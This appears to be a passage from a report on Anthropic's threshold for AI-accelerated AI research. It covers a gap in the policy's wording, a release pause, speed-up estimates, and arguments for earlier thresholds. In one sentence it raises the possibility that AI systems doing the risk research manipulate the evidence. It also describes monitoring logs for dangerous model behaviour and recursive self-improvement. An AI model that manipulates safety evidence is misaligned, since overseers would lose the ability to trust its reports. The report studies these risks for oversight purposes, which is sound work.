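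The two statements also leave a gap in the rules. The policy's requirement for outside review depends on whether a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no model has, it isn't clear that the requirement applies. Anthropic promises outside review anyway in its plan for this threshold, and METR's work suggests that the company is willing to allow it. But Anthropic should fix the wording before anyone has a reason to rely on the gap.

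Under its plan, Anthropic would also fund ambitious research into protecting models from the best-resourced attackers. It would keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for dangerous behaviour by people or models. Its own testers would have to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

Its recommendation for the whole industry is stricter. A developer should argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any employee, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since by then they may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment.

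### The pause in general releases

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. But he argues that AI is overtaking people in one field after another, and that developers need to slow down enough to steer its development. He proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, "speed limits" to prevent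 full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI.

Anthropic's policy didn't require the pause, although it came 20 days after the determination. The company's plan for this threshold contains no pause, and the policy commits it to delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Both conditions are hard to meet while several companies have similarly capable models and know little about one another's safeguards.

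Amodei had called for a slower pace earlier in the autumn, before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The most likely explanation is that the same concern about speed led to both the declaration and the pause. The declaration may have made the pause easier to justify, but the published reasons don't show that it caused the pause.

The pause also only partly addresses the hazard behind the threshold, because models can speed up research inside the company whether or not customers can use them. Holding back a release reduces misuse by outsiders and may free staff to work on safety, but it could leave the acceleration unchanged. It would also widen the gap between Anthropic's models and those outsiders can test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used public models to study the abilities that matter for AI research, and reported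 that these were becoming harder to measure. A longer pause would make public models a poorer guide to the ones doing the research. A speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes would address the hazard more directly, but enforcing it would require a reliable way to measure the speed.

### Better data or an earlier threshold

One response is that experts can analyse the speed-up but need better data. Two METR researchers support part of this view in a July note (METR, 2026) about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven economists. The researchers explain that the key quantity is the strength of the feedback from better models to faster research, and that analysts can break it down into separate effects and estimate each one. The most uncertain effect is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. AI companies hold a lot of relevant data they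 haven't released, and the paper lists what would help.

In the October investigation, access to internal records let outsiders produce a far better estimate than anyone could have made from public models. But the people who saw the most data, at METR and at Anthropic, still disagreed or were unsure about the cause. Publishing the data would let more people examine the question, but it wouldn't show how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

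The opposing view is that a feedback loop makes any threshold come too late. Cotra argues that as models improve they will speed researchers up more and more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An invented example shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose progress is now running at twice its old rate, and consider how long the next three years' worth of old progress would take:

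| Effect of each old year's worth of progress on speed | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 6 months | 5.5 months | 5 months | about 16.5 months |
| Doubles it | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |

In the last case, an eleven-week assessment would take longer than the third period it was supposed to measure. Delay matters even without further acceleration. If the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic took 118 days to announce it. At double speed, those 118 days would bring as much progress as nearly eight months at the old rate.

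Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The METR note lists several things that could end an acceleration, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's investigators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Wider opinion was already divided when experts met for a July 2025 workshop. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is on the way and others who see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Forecasters had also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up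 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The feedback argument is a good reason not to wait for proof, but it counts only against late thresholds. Experts can roughly estimate the current rate of progress, but what happens after that rate doubles is emergent, because it depends on how models, researchers and competing companies respond to one another. A threshold set where the feedback may already be strong leaves little time to build safeguards such as better protection against state-backed theft, which could take years.

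Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. A first threshold at 1.5 could be one of these. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his post of November 9. Six weeks is a modest gain, and the models of July might have passed 1.5 well before that. But the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to act on a number it had already published, without waiting for a forecast that nobody outside the company could examine.
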